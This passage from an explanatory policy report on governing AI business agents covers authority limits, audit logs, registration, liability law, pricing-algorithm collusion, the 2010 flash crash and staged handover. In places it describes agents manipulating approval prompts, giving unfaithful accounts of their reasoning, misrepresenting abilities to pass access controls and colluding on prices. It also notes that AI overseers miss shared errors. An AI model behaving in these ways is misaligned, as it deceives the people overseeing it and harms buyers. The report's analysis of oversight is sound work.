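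A rule about how an assistant presents its answer may protect shoppers better than a label. In Maier and colleagues' tests, asking for a neutral comparison table nearly eliminated the preference for sponsored flights. A regulator could require travel assistants to show such a table by default. The site might still choose the columns to suit its sponsors, for instance by leaving out baggage fees.

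### Limits on an agent's authority

An owner can reduce the harm from a disloyal director or a mistaken agent by limiting what the agent may do. The southern agent needs approval for orders above $20,000, but it could still spend $570,000 a day without approval by placing 30 orders of $19,000 each. It might do so without bad intent, because smaller orders go through faster. A cap on the daily total would prevent this. The owner should set the cap and let the director lower it but not raise it.

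A firm's internal limit on an agent does not always bind outsiders. A principal generally has to honor a deal within the agent's apparent authority, which is the authority the principal's conduct leads others to believe the agent has. If the wholesaler has paid for ten large orders from a supplier without complaint, it may have to pay for an eleventh that broke an internal limit the supplier didn't know about.

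Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, relies heavily on limits of this kind. The voluntary framework advises firms to restrict an agent's access to tools and data before deploying the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval, and to keep people accountable for the results.

Regulators could also require the companies that sell agents to build in such controls. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and identifies six interface features that a law could require, much as existing laws require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. One feature lets users write their own rules about which actions need approval, and another lets them stop the agent or take over from it.

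Both features have weaknesses. An agent that needs approval might word its requests in ways that nudge people to agree. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause trouble. If the director interrupts the southern agent after it has canceled one olive oil supplier but before it has ordered from another, the branch will run out of oil.

Feng and colleagues recommend starting with features that developers have little commercial reason to provide. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because users find it helpful, but few show whether the sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can reach, is still working.

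### Records of instructions and overrides

Logs help an owner find out whether an operator has misused an agent, but only if they cover every quote, not just the overrides. A full log would expose the director who corrected the ten quotes that were too high and left the ten that were too low. If the director had picked ten of the 20 wrong quotes at random, the chance of picking exactly the ten high ones would be 1 in 184,756.

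However, customers complain about quotes that are too high but not ones that are too low, so an honest director who acts only on complaints would leave the same record. The owner would have to ask how the director found the errors.

Feng and colleagues warn that an agent's own account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, and that too much detail can overwhelm the reader. It is safer to record facts that do not depend on the agent's explanation: each instruction and its author, the data, the model version, the action and any override. The owner also needs these facts to rerun the agent with a different instruction.

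Records like these make it easier for injured people to bring a case. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, points out that they can also help a firm defend itself.

The European Union's AI Act requires a firm that uses a "high-risk" system to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and assign a competent person to oversee it. The high-risk category includes systems that help to hire, promote or dismiss workers. It would cover an agent that recommends firing someone, as Luna did in San Francisco, but not one that only buys tomatoes. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties, which will apply to employment systems from December 2, 2027.

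Firms object that logs can expose trade secrets. The southern agent's log shows what each supplier charges and the lowest price the branch will accept from each customer, which would be valuable to a rival or the customers. Publishing logs could also harm buyers, because strategic delegation can raise prices when rivals know the instructions given to each other's agents. It is better to show logs only to the owner, an auditor or a court.

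A firm can keep a log private and still prove that nobody has altered it. A program turns the log into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character. Each week, the firm sends the hash to its accountant. In a dispute, an auditor computes the hash again from the log and checks it against the accountant's copy. This method catches later edits, but not an entry that was false from the start.

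### Registration and licensing

The wholesaler's logs are of little use to a supplier that does not know whose agent it is dealing with. Societies faced a similar problem when people began trading with strangers, and Hadfield and Koh trace legal identity to that change. In ancient Athens, for example, men had to register as citizens before they could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract.

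An agent could carry a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that other software can check. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats such credentials as part of the infrastructure that markets of AI agents will need. The southern agent's credential might show that the agent acts for the wholesaler, may spend up to $20,000 per order and must renew its permission every month. A supplier's software would refuse a $25,000 order from it. The supplier could no longer claim that the agent appeared to have more authority than it had.

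Registration does little about the conflict between the director and the owner, who both know whose agent it is. It mainly protects outsiders, and only if the registered party can pay. A firm could register its riskiest agents to a subsidiary with $1,000 in the bank, so registrants would need to carry insurance or post a deposit. People can also run openly available models on their own computers without registering them. If most businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents, honest operators would have a reason to register, but unregistered agents could still trade with each other.

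A register could record who owns an agent and how the agent has behaved. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. Lasting records can encourage good behavior, but they can also send most business to a few agents with long, favorable histories and keep out better newcomers. An agent's history is also a poor guide to its future behavior if its operator has since changed the model or the instructions.

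Licensing would go further by requiring approval before an agent could do certain kinds of work. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the licensing of human occupations, and suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need special training. Licensing would mainly address control failures. Testing an agent before any wholesaler relies on it might reveal that it tends to order ten times too much fish, but it will not stop a director from giving a licensed agent a self-serving instruction.

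A license also costs small firms more per decision. A $50,000 license adds 50 cents per decision for a firm whose agent makes 100,000 decisions a year, but $50 per decision for a firm whose agent makes 1,000. A developer could spread the cost by getting one license for all its customers, but the test would then miss how each customer's instructions change the agent's behavior.

In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced AI model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bill is aimed at the companies that develop such models, not at businesses that use them, such as a wholesaler that uses one to buy olive oil.

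### Competition law and pricing software

Agents that serve their own firms well can still harm buyers by keeping prices high together. The main US law against price fixing, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Chen (2026) explains in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* that courts have long treated tacit collusion as lawful because it involves no agreement. They also worry that punishing it would discourage firms from competing. EU law similarly lets a firm take its competitors' conduct into account when it sets prices.

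Sellers who agree on a price and then write software to enforce it break the law, just as they would if they set the price by hand. A poster seller on Amazon pleaded guilty to doing this. But if two firms' algorithms each learn to charge a high price and punish undercutting, as Werner's algorithms did, there may be no agreement for a court to find.

The hardest cases involve competitors that use the same software. US courts let tenants' claims against landlords go ahead, partly because the landlords had given private data to a company that also advised their competitors. The landlords had also raised rents even when this left apartments empty, which makes little sense for a landlord acting alone. Two courts rejected similar claims against hotels, which had adopted their software years apart and had not promised to follow its recommendations. In November 2025, the Department of Justice announced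 a settlement of its own case against RealPage, which makes rental pricing software.

California's *AB 325*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The term covers any method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price or another commercial term, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The law also prohibits coercing anyone to adopt a price that such an algorithm recommends. A companion law raised the maximum criminal penalties and added civil ones, the law firm Paul Weiss reports.

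AB 325 also makes lawsuits easier to start. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a plaintiff must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but does not have to allege any that tend to rule out independent action. If a case gets past this stage, the plaintiff can usually demand internal documents, and a log of the agent's instructions could become important evidence.

A commentary on Mondaq suggests that the law may prohibit little that was not already illegal, because a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion. For example, if two olive oil wholesalers buy the same program and it reads both firms' prices, they are probably using a common algorithm, but this is illegal only if there is also a conspiracy or coercion. If each wholesaler builds its own algorithm, they are not using a common one.

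Chen would rather regulate how pricing systems work, for example by restricting the data they use, than treat them like human conspirators. An experiment by Bichler and colleagues gives this idea some support. Agents that could not see a rival's prices charged less, although they also changed their own prices less often. But a ban on using competitors' data could backfire, because a firm that cannot see a rival's price will find it harder to undercut that price.

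### Why liability can save the reviewer

Liability makes someone pay for the harm an agent causes, which gives them a reason to prevent it. In the earlier example, a $6 review prevents $16 of loss, so a firm gains from the review only if it bears more than 37.5% of the loss. The wholesaler bears 30%, because it only refunds the goods, and would lose money on the review.

Suppose a new law makes the wholesaler liable for the other 70% as well. Some victims will not sue, and some who do will lose. If victims recover a fraction p of what the law entitles them to, then

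wholesaler's share of the loss = 0.30 + 0.70 × p

This share passes 37.5% when p reaches about 0.11, so the wholesaler would keep its reviewer even if victims recovered only 11 cents of every additional dollar it owed them. If it had borne only 10% of the loss to begin with, victims would have to recover about 31 cents for it to keep the reviewer.

### The foreseeability problem

Under ordinary negligence law, people are liable for harm they could have foreseen and did not take reasonable care to prevent. This rule works poorly for AI agents, because firms use them to find actions that nobody specified in advance. The broader the instruction, the easier it is for an operator to argue that the result was unforeseeable. Operators could therefore reduce their liability by giving the kind of vague instructions that made cheating easier in Köbis and colleagues' experiments.

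Courts could reduce this problem by asking whether a firm could foresee the kind of harm, rather than the exact event. The wholesaler cannot predict which jar of sauce its agent will mislabel, but if 1% of the agent's decisions go wrong, the wholesaler knows some mistakes will happen. A court might then find the wholesaler negligent for skipping a review that would have prevented more loss than it cost. This test works for errors common enough to show up in the logs, but not for a strange, one-off event.

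Strict liability makes the responsible party pay however careful it was. Hadfield and Koh note that even strict product liability now has exceptions for causes the maker could not foresee. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risks, would let victims recover damages without proving negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. But it covers only catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, so a restaurant with mislabeled sauce would have to rely on other laws.

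### Who should be liable

The simplest approach is to hold the registered person or firm liable for whatever its agent does. The wholesaler would then bear the whole loss and keep its reviewer. It would also have a reason to choose a reliable agent, write clear instructions and set sensible limits. But it might pay for a fault in the model that only the developer could have fixed.

A contract could make the developer pay for such faults, but a small wholesaler has little bargaining power against a large AI company. A separate model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto other businesses. Under the bill, a victim could sue the developer, the distributor or the firm that uses the AI model, and each would bear a share of the liability based on its contribution to the harm.

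Sometimes several agents cause harm together and nobody can tell which one was at fault. Suppose a restaurant's shipment of fish spoils after agents for a wholesaler, a supplier and a trucking company give each other conflicting instructions. If the law treated the three agents as one accountable entity, the restaurant could claim from a common fund without proving which agent made the mistake.

Such a fund can weaken each firm's reason to be careful. If three firms pay equally, the wholesaler bears only a third of the loss from its own agent's errors and will drop its reviewer, but with two firms it bears half and will keep the reviewer. A larger fund could charge members according to their past errors, as car insurers do, but it would need reliable logs.

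Under legal personhood, the alternative Hadfield and Koh describe, the agent would use its own assets to pay for the losses it causes. If those assets cover only a quarter of the losses, the wholesaler that supplied the assets risks only that quarter. The table compares these arrangements, assuming victims recover everything the law entitles them to.

| Who pays | Wholesaler's share of the loss | Does reviewing pay? |
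|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler refunds the goods only | 30% | No |
| Wholesaler pays for all harm, as the registered firm | 100% | Yes |
| Three firms pay equally into a fund | 33% | No |
| Agent pays from its own assets | 25% | No |

Taking an agent's money will change its behavior only if it needs the money for the goal it pursues. Legal personhood would also let agents keep and reinvest wealth, which would allow people's share of all wealth to shrink slowly, as in the earlier example of agency rents. Personhood might still be useful when no one else can be held liable for an agent, such as one that keeps trading after its owner goes bankrupt. In ordinary business, it is better to make the registered firm liable, because that firm controls the agent and usually has more to lose.

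Strict liability may favor large firms, however. A family business with $200,000 in assets can pay at most 10% of a $2 million loss, so it has less reason to be careful than a large competitor that could pay in full. Compulsory insurance would protect victims, but premiums might keep small firms from using agents.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could also hold back open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. People who release a model openly cannot control what strangers do with it. A developer that has to pay for a wholesaler's mistakes might prefer to run the wholesale business itself.

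### Liability proposals in the United States and Europe

In the United States, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026 and a draft of its text on December 2. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would also let regulators require developers to maintain a specified level of human oversight. The sponsors also want civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft is not law. If Congress passed it, most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

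The liability rule would probably not help the wholesaler's owner against the director. When the agent cuts prices on the director's instructions, the action is intended, and the owner may count as the developer's customer rather than a third party. A restaurant harmed by the agent's mistake would have a better claim, though against the developer and not the wholesaler.

Other proposals also focus on developers. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, so victims could sue over defective designs or missing warnings, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would impose a duty of care on firms that use AI as well as those that develop it. But the duty covers only foreseeable harm, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports, so operators could still argue they did not expect what their agents did.

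The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the firms that build and use an AI system. A revised EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim compensation for injuries and damaged property, but it does not cover a restaurant's lost sales.

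### What this means for the wholesaler

The wholesaler has to write some of its own rules because no single law provides a full set. The director should tell the owner about any instruction to the southern agent that could affect the director's bonus. The company that supplies the agent should disclose any commission it receives from sellers. If the owner pays the director a share of profit instead of sales, the director will have less to disclose.

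The agent's software should automatically record every instruction, quote and override in a log that the director can read but not edit. The director can approve large orders, except those from suppliers in which the director has a personal interest. Only the owner should approve a new goal, a higher spending limit or a different model.

If the agent mislabels a jar of sauce, the restaurant should be able to claim its full loss from the wholesaler, because the restaurant cannot tell whether the director, the agent or the developer was at fault. The wholesaler can then use its logs to find out. It might recover the money from the developer if the model was defective, or from the director if the director hid a conflict of interest. In a smaller firm, where the owner also operates the agent, nobody needs to disclose a bonus, but the restaurant still needs compensation for its lost day.

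## Managing the boundary and the pace of the handover

The wholesaler can't protect itself from other firms' agents by setting careful rules for its own agent. If those agents bid up the price of olive oil overnight, both branches pay more in the morning, including the one with a human manager.

Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy." People may design such an economy deliberately, or it may emerge as firms adopt agents for their own reasons. Sandbox economies also vary in permeability, which is how easily events in the agents' markets affect the human economy and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless something changes, a large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. Agents would then be taking part in the economy that people already use.

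### Who controls the boundary

The wholesaler could forbid the southern agent to deal with other agents, but its suppliers might still buy in agent-run markets and pass on the prices. No single firm can set how permeable the boundary is, because that depends on the choices of many firms. A firm that cuts itself off also bears the full loss of fast, cheap deals, while other firms get most of the added stability. Each firm therefore has a reason to stay connected, even if all of them would prefer a firmer boundary.

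An agent economy has to exchange something with the human one to do useful work. If it were completely sealed off, agents could trade olive oil with each other, but none of it would reach a restaurant. A sealed market is still a good place to test agents, and Tomašev and colleagues think high-risk industries may require such tests.

Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency* (2026), divides the boundary into six "gates" that regulators could open, close or make conditional separately. They cover legal standing, financial services, digital platforms, the physical world, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labor market. Access through a gate could depend on what an agent can do without a person. Donnat gives four sample rules:

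| What the agent does with little human direction | Condition on its access |
|---|---|
| Gathers data and learns from it | Platforms limit its requests and log the data it takes |
| Plans and carries out work | A person approves each job it accepts |
| Manages other agents and learns | It needs human permission to exceed a fixed amount of computing power |
| Creates or manages other agents | It can make ordinary payments but needs a person's co-signature to borrow or buy shares |

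It helps to look at agents and gates together because two changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. Donnat describes a start-up whose agent trades shares within limits on how much it may hold. Under competitive pressure, the managers remove the limits and let the agent trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. People at the firm must still sign those contracts, which limits the risk. Later, regulators let automated systems make binding commitments, and the clearinghouses that settle derivatives trades start accepting agents' orders directly. Each change looks reasonable to whoever makes it, but together they let the agent take on obligations faster than anyone can check, to firms that may not know they are dealing with software.

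Donnat's framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet used it to run a market. How a bank could measure "high" autonomy remains an open problem, and an agent might try to pass a gate by misrepresenting its abilities.

### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, a market shared by fast automated traders and slower people broke down within minutes. US share prices were already falling that afternoon on news of Europe's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

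According to the official report, whose summary appears in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold the first 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

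High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought many of the first contracts and then began trading them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Suppose an algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If that volume is 20,000 contracts, it sells 1,800. If traders resell the same contracts until volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400, even though no new investor is buying. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

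These traders would not have absorbed the whole sale. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found that the firms acting as middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. The high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell, while the slower middlemen changed theirs. The fund needed investors who would keep the contracts, but they could not or would not buy quickly enough. According to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by SEC official Berman (2010), buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to about 1,000.

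By 2:45 p.m. the E-mini had lost more than 5% in under five minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and trading resumed with an auction. Prices stabilized and soon began to rise, even though the algorithm was still selling. It had sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall and sold the other 40,000 over the next six minutes or so, while prices recovered. The size of the sale alone therefore cannot explain the crash, which also depended on how other traders reacted. Some accounts also blame deliberate manipulation.

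Individual stocks had no common pause, and some fared much worse. Each firm's trading system stopped at its own threshold, and its staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error. Some firms went back to manual trading, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could follow only some of the stocks. Many others withdrew from the market. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later canceled them.

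Berman points out that when shares in Procter & Gamble, a large consumer goods company, were down 23%, buyers in the entire market could not come up with $25 million to buy them. People passed up a bargain because they did not trust what they saw. The shares fell to 36% below the previous day's price, then rose more than 25% within five minutes.

### The safeguards that followed

From June 2010, all US markets had to pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. This meant firms would stop trading together, rather than each stopping when its own software did. In April 2013, exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, which block trades too far from a stock's recent price. The limit was 5% for the most heavily traded stocks and 10% for others, and it doubled around the market's opening and closing, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies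 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports. If a price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes, according to the exchanges' LULD Plan website.

The bands ran as a six-year pilot, which exposed faults in them. On August 24, 2015, some stocks paused repeatedly because trading kept restarting at bad prices, so the exchanges changed how they reopen trading. The bands also narrowed abruptly at 9:45 each morning, and more than 21% of all limit hits and pauses came in the next five minutes. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) removed that change and made the bands permanent. It cites an analysis by SEC economists which found that the bands reduced extreme short-lived price swings compared with the earlier pauses, though the result depended on the method.

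### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The crash is good evidence that a market can fail even when every program in it follows its instructions, and that an automatic pause can help when people are too slow to respond. Both lessons should apply to AI agents.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The trading programs of 2010 were much simpler than today's agents, which might notice that something was wrong and break such a loop, or might find new ways to cause one. All E-mini contracts are alike and trade on one exchange, which could stop every sale at once, but nobody can stop every sale of olive oil. The exchanges also canceled the worst trades, and a wholesaler cannot cancel a sale of fish that a restaurant has already served.

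The wholesaler's problem is easier in one respect, because someone must load the fish onto a truck, which may give the operations director hours to stop a bad order. But the right length for a pause depends on the cause of the trouble. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising US regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if important news was moving prices. If frost has destroyed the tomato crop, stopping purchases for an hour won't bring the old price back.

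### Proposed controls for agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight. In the first, AI overseers watch the market, enforce basic rules and flag anything suspicious. The second tier is also automated and can freeze a transaction while it gathers evidence. In the third, human experts decide only the most complex, novel or serious cases.

For example, an overseer might flag 30 orders of $19,000 each that the southern agent has placed with a new supplier within an hour. The second tier would hold the payments and collect the agent's instructions, the invoices and the supplier's registration. If these matched, it would release the money; otherwise, a person would decide.

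Gathering evidence could easily take longer than a hold can last. After the flash crash, regulators needed a few weeks to assemble the data on the E-mini, which trades in one place. They needed about three months for individual stocks because every exchange kept its records differently. Records of agents' purchases are likely to be even less uniform, so the second tier depends on firms first agreeing on a common format.

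Freezing transactions also doesn't help when agents fail to reach a deal. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, propose supervised markets in which agents would license creative work. They describe a seller's agent that offers a discount after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two. These agents will never agree, even if a discounted price would suit both sides, and they may repeat the mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. An overseer would have to count failed negotiations as well as suspicious sales.

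Another proposal is to give agents their own currency, which would partly insulate the rest of the economy from their trading. The protection comes from limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. Suppose agents can buy no more than $20,000 worth of credits a day without a person's approval. If a bidding war makes computing time ten times as expensive in credits, the agents run out of credits before they can spend much of their owners' money. Within one firm, a separate bank account with a fixed balance would give similar protection.

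A currency could also make agent markets fairer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same number of credits to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data or priority service. A family café would start with the same bidding power as a restaurant chain. The aim is that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

However, equal credits do not make the agents equally good at bidding, and agents may negotiate so often that small differences in skill add up. People without agents would need another way to take part. Someone could open 50 accounts to collect 50 shares, so the system would have to check that each account belongs to a different person, which raises privacy problems.

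Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying these ideas in supervised, limited-purpose pilots, such as managing a university campus's electricity or sharing water among farms in one district. The history of price bands supports starting with a pilot, since faults the designers had missed showed up in six years of data. It also suggests that a pilot may have to last long enough to include a bad day.

### A staged handover for the wholesaler

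Suppose the wholesaler's owner is considering using an agent at the northern branch too. The plan below is a proposal, although firms and exchanges have tried parts of it elsewhere.

At first, the agent would only draft orders for dry goods, and the manager would place the branch's orders without seeing the drafts. In Anthropic's trial, the agent's suggestions influenced the analysts, and hiding the drafts keeps the same thing from happening to the manager. The owner would then compare the two sets of orders on cost and how well they met demand. Before the handover, the owner should also record how many customers leave, how many negotiations fail and what errors cost suppliers and restaurants. Otherwise, nobody could tell later whether the agent had made things worse.

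Next, the agent would place the orders, with a person checking each one. In the earlier example, checking costs more than it saves only if the agent gets fewer than 0.375% of decisions wrong. A hundred orders without an error would say little about that, because an agent that gets 1% wrong has a 37% chance of managing it. The owner should wait for about 800 in a row, which an agent with an error rate of 0.375% would achieve only 5% of the time:

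(1 − 0.00375)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the person checking catches only 80% of errors, the number rises to about 1,000. Both numbers hold only if future orders resemble past ones, so the owner should also run the agent on data from the branch's worst weeks. After that, the agent could order dry goods on its own, with a person checking a random sample. Fresh food would go through the same stages last, because the branch can return unwanted rice but not spoiled fish.

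#### Comparing the branches

Simply comparing the branches' profits could mislead the owner. If the southern agent reserves scarce tomatoes overnight, it might add $2,000 to its branch's profit and cost the northern branch $3,000. The agent would appear to be $5,000 ahead, although the owner would have lost $1,000.

For goods that both branches need, the owner could let the agent buy for the whole company one week and the northern manager the next, then compare the company's total profit in the two weeks. The owner would need to value leftover stock at cost, or whoever buys second would benefit from the first buyer's surplus. To avoid rewarding competition between the branches, the owner should give more authority to any process that meets a fixed standard, which both or neither might meet, rather than to whichever ranks first.

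#### Returning control to people

Two agents can push a price up without either breaking its rules. Say a buyer's agent may pay up to 3% more than it paid last time, and a supplier's agent adds 3% after every sale. A case of olive oil that costs $40 in the morning costs about $54 after ten increases. Software that blocks any purchase more than 10% above the morning's price would stop the buyer's agent after the fourth increase, when the price reaches about $45.

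Other triggers might include a serious error in the random sample, a sudden rise in failed negotiations or a fault in the log. The software should stop the agent automatically, but only the owner should be able to restart it, since the director may have a bonus at stake. Deliveries already on the way should continue, and a fixed reorder rule could keep staples in stock.

If the owner switches off the agent, someone must be able to do its work. If the agent makes 400 purchases a day and a trained buyer can make 80, the branch needs five buyers to replace it. With two, it could handle the 160 most urgent purchases and leave the rest to the reorder rule. With none, the owner could not run the branch after switching off the agent. The traders who went back to manual work during the flash crash had the necessary skills but still could not keep up.

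Buyers could stay in practice by checking the random samples and running the branch themselves for one week every quarter. This costs money, especially if the agent is better at the job, so the owner should settle the cost before the handover, while the branch still has its buyers and their contacts. Donnat warns that such arrangements become harder to reverse as technology, business models and users' expectations come to depend on them.

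| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Pause automatically after a sharp price change | Stock and futures exchanges have used it, with measured benefits for price bands |
| Test limits in a pilot and revise them | Exchanges did this with price bands |
| Block some human decisions at random to learn their value | Zalando tested this on its managers' discounts |
| Hand over a branch in stages, with practice weeks for staff | Proposal |
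| Use fixed standards and alternate weeks to compare branches | Proposal |
| Tiered oversight, agent currencies and equal credits | Proposals |

### Where these controls could fail

An AI overseer, like the wholesaler's AI reviewer in the earlier example, may miss the same errors as the agents it watches. Tomašev and colleagues do not test how often this would happen, but it matters in their design because people would see only the cases that the automated tiers passed to them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transactions are bad and the overseer flags 60 of them. The human experts would not see the other 40, however good they are. If they also checked 500 unflagged transactions at random, they would find about two bad ones, enough to show that the overseer was missing some.

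Simple rules provide another defense. The software that paused E-mini trading worked regardless of why the price was falling, and no trader could have prevented the pause by arguing against it. A fixed limit on spending or price changes is similarly hard to manipulate, though it will sometimes block a sensible purchase.

Limits can also protect established firms and managers. A northern manager who helps write the standard for a handover could choose one that no agent will ever meet. In stock markets, the exchanges run the committee that oversees the price bands. A comment letter that the SEC summarized in 2019 argued that such committees would be better informed and less influenced by conflicts of interest if they included outsiders. The wholesaler could ask its accountant to help set the standard and make each limit expire after a year unless the owner renews it. Neither step would help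 a new agent-run competitor if regulators wrote their rules to suit older firms.

Finally, trade may move to places or times that the limits do not cover. The price bands apply during regular trading hours, and US exchanges are preparing to trade overnight. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out the exchanges' proposal for bands of at least 20% above and below recent prices between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The exchanges would start with simple bands and use the resulting data to design better ones. Some private trading systems that operate overnight already have 20% bands, so competition does not always eliminate safeguards.

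Agents trading olive oil could probably switch markets more easily than stock traders can, since olive oil has no official exchange. Regulators might do better to apply limits at a point that most trade must pass through, such as bank payments. An agent that moves to a platform without trading pauses still has to pay its suppliers, and it can avoid the banks only if those suppliers accept another kind of money.
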